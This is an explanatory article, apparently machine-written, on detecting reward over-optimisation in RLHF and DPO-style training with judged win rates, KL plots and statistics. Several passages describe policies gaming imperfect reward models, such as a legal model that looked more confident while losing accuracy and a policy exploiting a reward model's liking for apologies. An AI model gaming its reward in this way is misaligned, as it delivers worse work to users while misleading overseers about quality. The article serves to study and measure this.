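# Measuring over-optimisation in RLHF with judged win rates and log-probabilities

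## What over-optimisation is and why it is measured indirectly

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's choices between answers. It suits tasks that people can judge more easily than they can specify, such as writing a helpful reply or a faithful summary. Developers first fit a scoring model to the choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The scores only approximate what people want, so with enough training the answers can keep scoring higher while they stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

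RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists it alongside instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a program can check. RLHF, which trains a model on human preferences, is mostly used to improve style, tone and helpfulness, which a program can't check.

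### From preference pairs to a trained model

Training starts from a language model that already follows instructions. The copy being trained is called the policy, and a frozen copy, called the reference model, is used to measure how far the policy has moved from the starting point. The training data are preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label from a person or another model that marks one response as preferred and the other as rejected.

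Most methods connect these labels to a numerical reward through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden reward r, and that

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give A a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, so a reward has no natural zero.

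A reward model is a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and response. Developers fit it by minimising, over all the pairs,

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

which falls as the model scores the preferred response further above the rejected one. Its purpose, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) puts it, is to remove the need to ask a human about every response that the policy generates.

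Reinforcement learning then runs in a loop. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) shifts probability towards responses with higher scores. The score is the proxy reward. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts in this way, and subtracted a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

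total reward = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y|x) is the probability of the response under the policy, and π_ref(y|x) is its probability under the reference model. Suppose the policy gives a response a log-probability of −40 and the reference model gives it −46. The log-ratio is 6, so the policy is about 400 times more likely to produce that response, and with β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.3 units of reward. The average of this log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence between the two models, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

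Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to stop the policy collapsing onto a single type of answer and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had used the same penalty a year earlier, and according to Lambert most RLHF implementations still use it in 2026.

Best-of-n sampling optimises against a reward model without changing the policy. The starting model generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the resulting KL divergence from the starting model as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. This makes best-of-n convenient for experiments, because researchers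 can increase the optimisation by known amounts.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it to replace a pipeline that they found complex and often unstable. Their derivation begins with the KL-penalised objective above, whose best possible policy has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

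The term Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to one and which nobody can compute in practice. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair share a prompt, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy itself:

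DPO loss = −log σ( β log [π(preferred|x) / π_ref(preferred|x)] − β log [π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)] ).

The implicit reward of a response is β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. Suppose β = 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response from −52 to −50 and lowers that of the rejected response from −55 to −60. The implicit rewards are then 0.2 and −0.5, so the margin is 0.7 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40. The margin and loss would be the same if the two log-probabilities had instead fallen to −53 and −63, so the loss can improve while the preferred response becomes less likely.

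Other methods keep the margin and change the function applied to it. For a margin m, IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses (m − 1)² and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses max(0, 1 − m). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) calls all three methods direct alignment algorithms.

### Over-optimisation, overfitting and unstable runs

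Over-optimisation is further training that raises the measure being optimised while true quality stalls or falls. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Some papers define it more narrowly; *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) counts only the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. The wider definition is more useful for deciding when to stop a run, because training that raises the score without improving quality is already wasted and moves the policy further from a model that worked.

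*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an example of over-optimisation in a legal reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning against a proxy reward. The proxy reward rose, but accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. After training, the model got 141 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got 4 right that it had previously missed. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. A score for how confident and lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum, so a reader judging by appearance would have thought the later model was better.

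An imperfect reward model does not always lead to over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy still ranks all responses correctly, so selecting the highest scorer does no harm. Errors are dangerous when they correlate with something the policy can produce more of. For example, if a reward model overrates length, training can easily raise the score by making answers longer.

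Rafailov and colleagues (2024) set out two usual explanations for such errors. First, during reinforcement learning the policy keeps generating responses unlike those in the preference data, and the reward model may give high scores to poor ones. Second, the reward model can learn a spurious correlation from the data, such as a link between confident phrasing and being preferred. The KL penalty addresses the first problem by keeping the policy close to familiar text, but it does little about the second when the flaw already affects ordinary answers.

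Overfitting is a different fault from over-optimisation, although the two often occur together. A model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training pairs and so does worse on new pairs of the same kind, which can be tested with held-out pairs. A reward model that passes this test can still be over-optimised, because the policy comes to produce responses unlike those in the pairs. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) separates the two by stage. The reward model overfits while it learns from the pairs, and over-optimisation follows when the policy trains against it.

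Their small example shows how one can lead to the other. There are three possible responses. The first has a true reward of 1, and the other two have 0. The data compare the first with the second 1,000 times, and the first with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third response wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it wins, raising its score further above the first's always lowers the loss, so the gap can grow without limit. A policy trained hard on those scores ends up always giving the third response, which has a true reward of 0, because of one unlucky label.

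DPO combines reward modelling and policy optimisation into one stage, which makes overfitting and over-optimisation harder to distinguish, but there is still a practical test. If the loss falls on training pairs but rises on held-out pairs, the policy is overfitting. If both losses keep falling while the policy's own answers get worse, it is over-optimising.

An unstable or broken run has mechanical causes, such as a bug or a learning rate that is too high. Lambert lists two warning signs, a very large KL divergence and a drop of 10 to 20 points on benchmarks that preference training normally hardly changes, such as tests of general knowledge. The training measure often falls or fluctuates in a broken run, whereas it can still look good in an over-optimised one.

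Bad text alone does not show which of the two faults has occurred. Stiennon and colleagues printed summaries from a policy that they had deliberately pushed too far against an early reward model. The optimiser had worked as designed, but the summaries repeated the same misspelt formula, with people who "stubbornly" put things off and a plea for help at the end. They still conveyed the gist of the posts. One fault can also lead to the other. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, and a policy that exploited this so persistently that the reinforcement learning run collapsed.

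### Why nobody can watch true quality during training

The legal model was easy to diagnose because its questions had right answers. Most preference training uses requests with no right answer. For these, true quality means what people would think of the policy's answers if they read them carefully. The existing labels don't measure this because they cover older responses, and the policy generates new ones after every update.

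Collecting fresh human labels at every checkpoint would solve the problem, but it takes more labelling than most teams can manage. To tell whether people prefer a checkpoint's answers 52% of the time or only 50%, 2,500 independent comparisons are barely enough, because they give a standard error of one percentage point. Ten checkpoints would need 25,000 comparisons. The whole summarisation dataset of Stiennon and colleagues held about 65,000, and collecting the training data took thousands of hours of labellers' time.

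Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by treating one large reward model, the gold reward model, as the truth. They used it to label pairs and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They could then compute both the proxy and gold rewards at every step, and watch the gold reward rise and then fall. A team training a real product has no gold model, because the truth it cares about is its users' preferences.

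An RLHF run that uses a separate reward model at least has a proxy-reward curve. The team can plot it, pay for human labels at a few checkpoints, and look for the point where the proxy reward and the human judgments diverge. Direct alignment algorithms provide no such curve because they train no separate reward model. The standard versions also generate no new responses during training, so nothing in the run scores the current policy's outputs.

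The implicit reward is a poor replacement. On the fixed training pairs, it measures how well the policy separates two old responses. Its average over the policy's own new responses is, by definition, β times the KL divergence from the reference model. A DPO run with β = 0.1 that has moved 20 nats from the reference model will therefore have an average implicit reward of 2.0, whether its answers have become better or worse. Comparing this measure of distance with true quality can show how far the policy had moved when quality began to fall, but quality must be measured separately.

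Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's preferences between answers as a stand-in for gold reward. Log-probabilities were also readily available, since every direct alignment algorithm already computes them for both responses in each pair. Both measurements are practical to repeat at every checkpoint, which is why so much of the evidence on over-optimisation in these methods rests on them. Researchers can check them against an independent reward model and human evaluation, which require more resources.

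- A judge is a language model that picks the better of two answers, at the cost of generating the policy's answers and one or two model calls per prompt, and the share of prompts on which it picks the policy's answer over a fixed comparison answer shows that judge's taste in text the policy really produces.
- Log-probabilities cost one pass of each known response through the policy, with no new text to generate, and show how likely the policy is to give that response, which is not the same as how good its own answers are.
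- An independent reward model needs preference data and a training run of its own, after which scoring is cheap, and it estimates the quality of the policy's answers with a model that training never optimised against.
- Human evaluation costs paid hours for every new checkpoint and observes what particular people prefer under particular instructions, the closest of the four to true quality.

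## Plotting quality against distance from the starting model

A quality score for the finished model alone can't show whether training stopped too early or went too far. Teams save checkpoints throughout the run, measure the quality of each, and plot the results against distance from the reference model. If the run has over-optimised, quality levels off or falls at larger distances while the proxy reward keeps rising. In a real run, the vertical axis shows a judged win rate or an independent reward model's score instead of gold reward.

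The horizontal axis is usually d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a model, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like an ordinary distance. Gao and colleagues found that KL also grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when they used no KL penalty, so checkpoints saved at regular intervals in such a run are spaced fairly evenly along the axis.

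Repeating the run with several values of β, the strength of the KL penalty, gives more points, because a smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model. If the runs all lie on one curve, distance predicts quality and β only determines where on the curve a run ends. If they lie on separate curves, the team has to compare whole curves, because two endpoints could differ only because one run had moved further than the other. The prompts and sampling settings should stay the same at every checkpoint, and the plot should include the starting model at d = 0.

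### Estimating the KL divergence

An exact KL divergence would need a sum over every possible response, so teams average the log-ratio over a sample of the policy's answers to held-out prompts:

KL ≈ (1/N) Σ [log π(yᵢ|xᵢ) − log π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ)].

Suppose three answers have log-probabilities of −80, −95 and −60 under the policy, and −90, −93 and −67 under the reference model. The differences are 10, −2 and 7, so the estimated KL divergence is their mean, 5 nats, and d is about 2.2. The second difference is negative because that answer is more likely under the reference model. This can happen for a single answer even though the true KL divergence is never negative. A real estimate needs hundreds of answers.

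The log-probability of an answer here is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. A policy that differs from the reference model by an average of 0.05 nats per token therefore has a KL of 10 nats if its answers are 200 tokens long, and 20 nats if they are 400 tokens long. Longer answers can move a checkpoint to the right on the plot even when the average difference per token is the same. The answers must also be fresh samples from the policy's unaltered probabilities. Using responses from the preference data, or answers generated by always taking the most likely token, would give an estimate of a different quantity.

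Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, proposed a variant that many RLHF libraries now use. With r = π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x), it averages (r − 1) − log r, which is never negative. Its expected value is the true KL because r − 1 averages zero. In his test on two overlapping normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005, its standard deviation was 1.4 times the true KL, compared with 20 times for the plain estimate.

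The never-negative variant can do much worse on language models. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, used DPO to train GPT-2, a small language model, to write positive film reviews, then estimated its KL from the starting model on 512 prompts. With one response per prompt, the plain estimate averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, while the variant averaged 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Occasionally the trained model wrote a negative review that the starting model was far more likely to write, which made r enormous.

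The plain estimate is accurate enough for a plot, since an error of 0.16 nats at a KL of 6.76 changes d by only about 0.03. Amini and colleagues reduced the standard deviation further, to 0.11, by computing the exact KL over all possible next tokens at each position of a sampled response. Their method requires the full next-token distributions from both models, while the plain estimate needs only one stored log-probability per token from each.

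Best-of-n sampling needs no such estimate, because its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n. The derivation ranks all possible responses by reward on a scale u from 0 to 1, so that a random response is equally likely to fall anywhere on it. The best of n responses then has density n·u^(n−1), and averaging log(n·u^(n−1)) over that density gives the formula. For n = 1,000, the KL is 5.9 nats, which corresponds to d = 2.4 on the plot.

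This derivation treats every response as distinct. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound on the true KL. The paper's counterexample to exact equality is a model with only two possible answers, each with probability one half. Always choosing the better one gives a KL of at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close for long answers, where the same text rarely comes up twice, but it can be far too high for one-word answers.

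### The experiment with a gold reward model

The standard form of this plot, with fitted curves, comes from Gao and colleagues. Their 6-billion-parameter gold reward model came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on following instructions. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They left out two even smaller proxies because these did little better than chance.

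They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, which means that the curves show gains over the starting point. Two formulas described the rise and fall of the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d).

The constant a determines the early gains, and b determines how quickly they shrink. Both depend on the method and the proxy. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher. But in the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of a fitted all the proxy sizes.

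The researchers found these formulas by trial and error, so a good fit to the original data is weak evidence for them. There is better evidence for the best-of-n formula, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then accurately predicted the gold scores in a later experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They gave the reinforcement learning formula an easier test, fitting it to the early part of each curve and comparing it with the later part. That formula also can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) removes that problem, but the researchers found that it extrapolated substantially worse.

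The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. On a single prompt the gold reward can vary erratically with n, so a handful of prompts isn't enough to find the peak. When Gao and colleagues asked what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, and the gold score had recovered to 0.55.

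Random error in the proxy doesn't explain why the average gold reward falls. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then choosing responses with higher proxy scores always raises the average gold reward. The gold reward rises by Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)) times the rise in the proxy, which is half if the two variances are equal. So a widening gap between proxy and gold is normal even while the policy is improving. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to a different kind of error, which arises on responses unlike the ones the proxy learned from.

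They also varied the KL penalty. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the starting model, so a stronger penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. A stronger penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance, however, so a team comparing two penalties by proxy reward could judge one better when their gold rewards were the same. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to other training settings, so it is worth repeating the comparison in a new setup.

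Policy size mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion because it started from a better position, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

### Finding the peak

The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero. For reinforcement learning the slope is

dR/dd = a − b·log d − b,

so log d* = a/b − 1. This gives the position of the peak and, after substitution into the original formula, its height:

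d* = exp(a/b − 1) and R* = b·d*.

For example, if a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d* = e² ≈ 7.4, a KL of about 55 nats, and the gain there is about 1.48.

| d | KL (nats) | Gain in quality, R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.29 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 1.48 |
| 12 | 144 | 1.24 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 0.00 |

The policy makes 87% of its possible gain in the first 16 nats and the remaining 13% over the next 39, so stopping well before the peak loses little quality. At 403 nats the policy is no better than the model it started from.

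For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the curve peaks at d* = a/(2b) with a height of R* = a²/(4b). With a = 0.6 and b = 0.15, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 responses. Gao and colleagues caption a plot of predicted maximum scores with a/(2b), but that expression gives the position of the peak, not its height.

Both formulas are easy to fit. Dividing the reinforcement learning formula by d gives R/d = a − b·log d, so a plot of R/d against log d should be a straight line with slope −b, and two checkpoints are enough to draw it. In the table, R/d falls from 0.46 at d = 2 to 0.32 at d = 4 while log d rises by 0.69, which gives b = 0.2 and a = 0.6. A team could in principle use this fit to predict the peak at 55 nats when the run had reached only 16.

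Small measurement errors can move the forecast peak a long way, because it depends exponentially on a/b. If the first quality measurement were 0.03 too high and the second 0.03 too low, the predicted peak would move to about 33 nats. With the errors reversed, it would move to about 112 nats. More checkpoints narrow this range, but only measurements on both sides of a peak are convincing evidence of it, so at least one run should continue until quality has clearly fallen.

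### Why equal distances can mean different things

KL works well as an axis within one training method but poorly for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to over-optimise it. Best-of-n picks from the starting model's responses, and its KL grows only with the logarithm of n. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy produced by the previous step. With the illustrative values above, a PPO policy at 20 nats would still be improving, while a best-of-n system at 8 nats would have passed its peak.

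Beirami and colleagues point to several studies in which best-of-n achieved a better win rate for a given KL than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. This doesn't make best-of-n better overall, because reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, although it moved further from the starting model to get there. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, which is the fairer plot for methods that share a proxy.

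Some changes increase KL without affecting quality. If a policy learns to begin every answer with the same harmless phrase, and the reference model would use that phrase once in 1,000 answers, the habit alone adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, of KL. This is more than the KL from choosing the best of 1,000 responses. The plot would then show a large distance from the reference model with no gain in quality.

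The opposite case is more dangerous, because a policy can do serious damage while staying close to the reference model. Suppose that the reference model gives a certain kind of answer with a tiny probability q, and the policy gives it with a larger but still small probability α. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, use the approximation

KL ≈ α log(α/q).

If q is one in a billion and α is 1%, the change adds only about 0.16 nats to the distance from the original model. One user in a hundred would get an answer that the original model practically never gave, yet the checkpoint would sit near the left edge of the plot. Average quality might not reveal the problem either, since it would fall by only 0.1 points if each of these answers scored 10 points below normal. Reading a sample of the policy's worst answers at each checkpoint is an easy precaution, though a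 random sample of 100 answers will miss a behaviour that affects 1% of them about a third of the time.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than exponentially, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL, yet are no better than the starting model. One can construct such a policy from the starting model by raising the probability of the responses that the proxy overrates by more than some large amount t, until their total probability is about c/t. This raises the average proxy reward by about c, while the KL required shrinks towards zero as t grows.

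This proves that such policies exist, but training may never find them. The two open reward models that the researchers tested mostly appeared to have light tails, and a search for token sequences with unusually high scores found none worth exploiting. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. A small KL still can't guarantee that a policy is safe, because that would depend on errors that nobody has measured directly.

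### How preference data affects the safe distance

A proxy trained on more comparisons should tolerate more optimisation, and Gao and colleagues found that more data raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation. Their proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. They found no clean formula for the effect of data, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026, proposes one.

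Its theoretical model treats the gold rewards of all possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the proxy learns from M comparisons and the policy may move at most K nats, the average gain can't exceed

σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and contain no information about any others. The best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above average, so even perfect use of the data has a ceiling. Once K passes roughly log(pM), further movement can't raise this ceiling, and it gives the policy more room to exploit the proxy's errors.

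The safe budget therefore grows very slowly. Doubling the number of comparisons adds log 2, or about 0.7 nats. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds 6.2 nats.

The paper's experiments used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The researchers trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and optimised against them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any level of optimisation. With the smallest proxy and noise-free labels, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M.

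Those results are strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but they don't establish the exact formula. A curve based on log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the same proxy, and it fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. The advantage of √(log M) was clearer for the larger proxies. The experiments measured the heights of the peaks, whereas the rule for the KL budget comes from the theory. The researchers optimised by best-of-n and by reweighting responses that the starting model had generated. They trained no policies and used no human labels.

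The formula can't give a KL limit for a real run, because nobody knows p and reinforcement learning uses more KL than the idealised policies in the proof. But it is a reason not to raise the limit in proportion to the data. A team that doubles its preference data should expect the peak to move only a little, and should plot the curve again to find the new peak.

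## Measuring win rates with a language model as judge

A judged win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the policy's answer to a fixed comparison answer. It depends on several choices that the team should settle before the run starts, because changing one during the run can shift the win rate even if the policy stays the same.

### Setting up the comparison

The prompts should resemble those the policy will meet in use, and none should appear in the training pairs, because the policy may have memorised parts of those answers. Quality can peak at different points for different kinds of request, so a set of mostly coding questions may give a different curve from a set of casual chat. A second set of prompts, kept in reserve, is useful for checking the result.

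The comparison answer determines where the curve starts and how steep it is. If the answers come from the reference model, the curve starts at about 50%, because the policy begins as a copy of that model. A later value clearly below 50% means that the judge prefers the answers the model gave before training. Answers from the dataset give policies of different sizes the same baseline, but the starting point depends on how good those answers are.

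Comparing a policy's answers with those of a much stronger model leaves plenty of room for improvement but makes small changes harder to detect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, adding 0.2 to the policy's reward raises a win rate of 50% to 55%, but raises a win rate of 5% only to 6%. Random error is smaller near 5%, but not by enough to compensate, so detecting the change takes four to five times as many prompts. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested policies with 3 billion parameters on AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark that uses a strong model's answers for comparison. The policies won only 4% to 7% of the time, which makes a peak hard to locate.

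The judging prompt defines what counts as better. A prompt that only asks which summary is better leaves the standard to the judge, while one that asks which summary covers the main points without unnecessary detail penalises padding. The two prompts could therefore give different win-rate curves for a policy whose summaries grow longer during training. The prompt should also require a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read.

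Judges often favour an answer because of its position. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer comes first on 20% of prompts, and prefers the policy's answer on 60% of the rest. The policy's win rate is 68% if its answer always comes first and 48% if it always comes second. A random order gives 58% on average. Judging every pair in both orders, and awarding half a win when the verdicts conflict, also gives 58%, with about a fifth less variance. Using both orders doubles the number of judge calls, so a team with plenty of spare prompts gains more by judging more of them in random order. With either method, position bias still pulls the win rate towards 50%, which makes real changes look slightly smaller.

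Win rates also depend on the treatment of ties, and the safest default is to count a tie as half a win. Suppose an early checkpoint wins 45% of comparisons, loses 35% and ties 20%, and a later one wins 50%, loses 40% and ties 10%. Counting a tie as half a win gives both checkpoints a win rate of 55%. Counting it as a loss gives 45% and then 50%, an apparent improvement that comes entirely from the lower tie rate. Dropping ties gives 56.3% and then 55.6%, but also changes which prompts count at each checkpoint.

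The policy's sampling settings, including the temperature (which controls how random the answers are) and the maximum length, should match those in use. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour being measured. It may not reduce the noise either. In one of the paper's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer. The total variance of a single score stays the same, but all of it now comes from the choice of questions, so averaging repeated answers can't reduce it. Sampling at temperature 1 also allows the same answers to be used for the KL estimate on the horizontal axis.

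The judge should be a dated version of a model, since a provider can change the model behind a general name. The team should also save every answer so that, if the provider retires the judge, they can rescore the whole curve with a new one instead of joining two curves from different judges. Rescoring ten checkpoints on 256 prompts, with each pair of answers judged in both orders, takes 5,120 judge calls and no new answers from the policy.

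### The experiment on direct alignment algorithms

Rafailov and colleagues used this method to test whether DPO and similar methods over-optimise in the way Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF with a separate reward model. They used models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family of language models. They first trained each model to imitate example summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it with DPO, IPO or SLiC on about 92,000 pairs of summaries, using seven values of β. They trained each of the 63 combinations of method, size and β for one epoch, or one pass through the data.

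Each policy summarised 256 held-out posts at temperature 1. A dated snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo then compared each summary with the one in the dataset, presented in random order. The researchers evaluated the final models and four checkpoints spaced evenly through each run. The paper doesn't include the wording of the judging prompt or a rule for ties, so another team could not reproduce its win rates exactly from the text.

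With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference model. Within a single epoch, most runs with a weak KL constraint reached their best win rate in the first quarter of the data, then declined while the KL divergence kept growing. A quarter of the data is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates at the batch size of 128, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of those updates. A first measurement at the end of the epoch would have missed the peak in these runs.

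With the same settings, the smallest models, with 1 billion parameters, moved much further from the reference model than the larger ones did. They also reached lower win rates, which began to fall almost immediately. Models trained with IPO generally stayed closer to the reference model than those trained with DPO or SLiC, and over-optimised less. The largest IPO model's win rate fell little or not at all.

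The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, did about as well. Since the best-of-n formula is a quadratic in d, we can't tell from these data which of the two formulas is right. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall with distance is stronger than the evidence for any particular equation.

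The researchers trained each combination only once and reported no error bars. A single curve is therefore weak evidence, but the pattern across many runs is more convincing. If the true win rate were constant and the errors independent, the first of five checkpoints would have the highest measured win rate only a fifth of the time. However, the runs shared prompts and training data, so they are not fully independent. The researchers also found a decline at larger distances when they trained Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, on a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness.

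### Repetitions with newer models

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent repetition in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on pairs of Reddit summaries for four epochs, then used GPT-4 to compare its summaries of 512 held-out posts with those of the reference model. They also trained the model with χPO and SquaredPO, two variants of DPO that measure distance from the reference model differently.

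| Epochs | DPO win rate | χPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

After four epochs of DPO, the judge preferred the original model about two times out of three. The other columns help rule out a measurement fault, since a change in the judge or an unusual set of posts should have affected all three methods. The experiment gives weaker evidence that the win rate rose before it fell. The first measurement came after a full epoch, and a win rate of 51.8% on 512 prompts is too close to 50% to show that DPO had improved the model. The comparison also somewhat favours SquaredPO because the researchers proposed that method, although they used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

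Nguyen and colleagues repeated part of the experiment without a language-model judge. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on Reddit summaries for two epochs, with three random seeds, and used a gold reward model to label the training pairs and decide the winners. With β = 0.01, DPO and most of the existing methods meant to improve on it peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The early peak therefore can't be due only to bias in GPT-4's judgments.

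Both studies used newer policies than Rafailov and colleagues, but Pipano and colleagues still used GPT-4 as the judge, and Nguyen and colleagues replaced the judge altogether. Neither study tested whether the peak would fall at the same point with a judge from 2026.

### How many prompts a win rate needs

If each prompt gives a win or a loss, the standard error of a win rate p measured on n prompts is

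SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

With 256 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so a measured win rate of 50% is compatible with a true value from about 44% to 56%.

The difference between two checkpoints is noisier still. If each checkpoint answers its own random sample of 256 prompts, the standard error of the difference is √2 times larger, or 4.4 points. A true fall of 3 points would then produce a statistically significant result only about 10% of the time. To detect a fall of size δ with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, each checkpoint needs about

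n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 / δ²

prompts. The first two numbers set the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection, and 0.25 is the variance of a single win or loss near 50%. For δ = 0.03, the answer is about 4,400 prompts per checkpoint. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, includes a calculation of this kind.

These formulas give a standard error of about 3.1 points for the difference between two independent win rates near 50%, each measured on 512 prompts. In the experiment by Pipano and colleagues, the win rate fell by 6.8 points between the first and second epochs, which is a little over two standard errors, and by 17.1 points in total, which is more than five. Their design was more precise than this calculation assumes, because they used the same posts each time.

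### Using the same prompts at every checkpoint

Some prompts are easier for a policy to win than others, usually at every checkpoint. If two checkpoints answer the same prompts, much of this variation cancels when the team subtracts one score from the other prompt by prompt. The variance of the paired difference between scores A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

where the covariance measures how far the two checkpoints win and lose on the same prompts.

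Suppose that an early checkpoint wins on 560 of 1,000 prompts and a later one wins on 530. The verdict changes from a win to a loss on 130 prompts and from a loss to a win on 100. The other 770 verdicts stay the same. The paired standard error depends almost entirely on the changed verdicts:

SE = √((0.13 + 0.10 − 0.03²) / 1,000) = 1.5 points.

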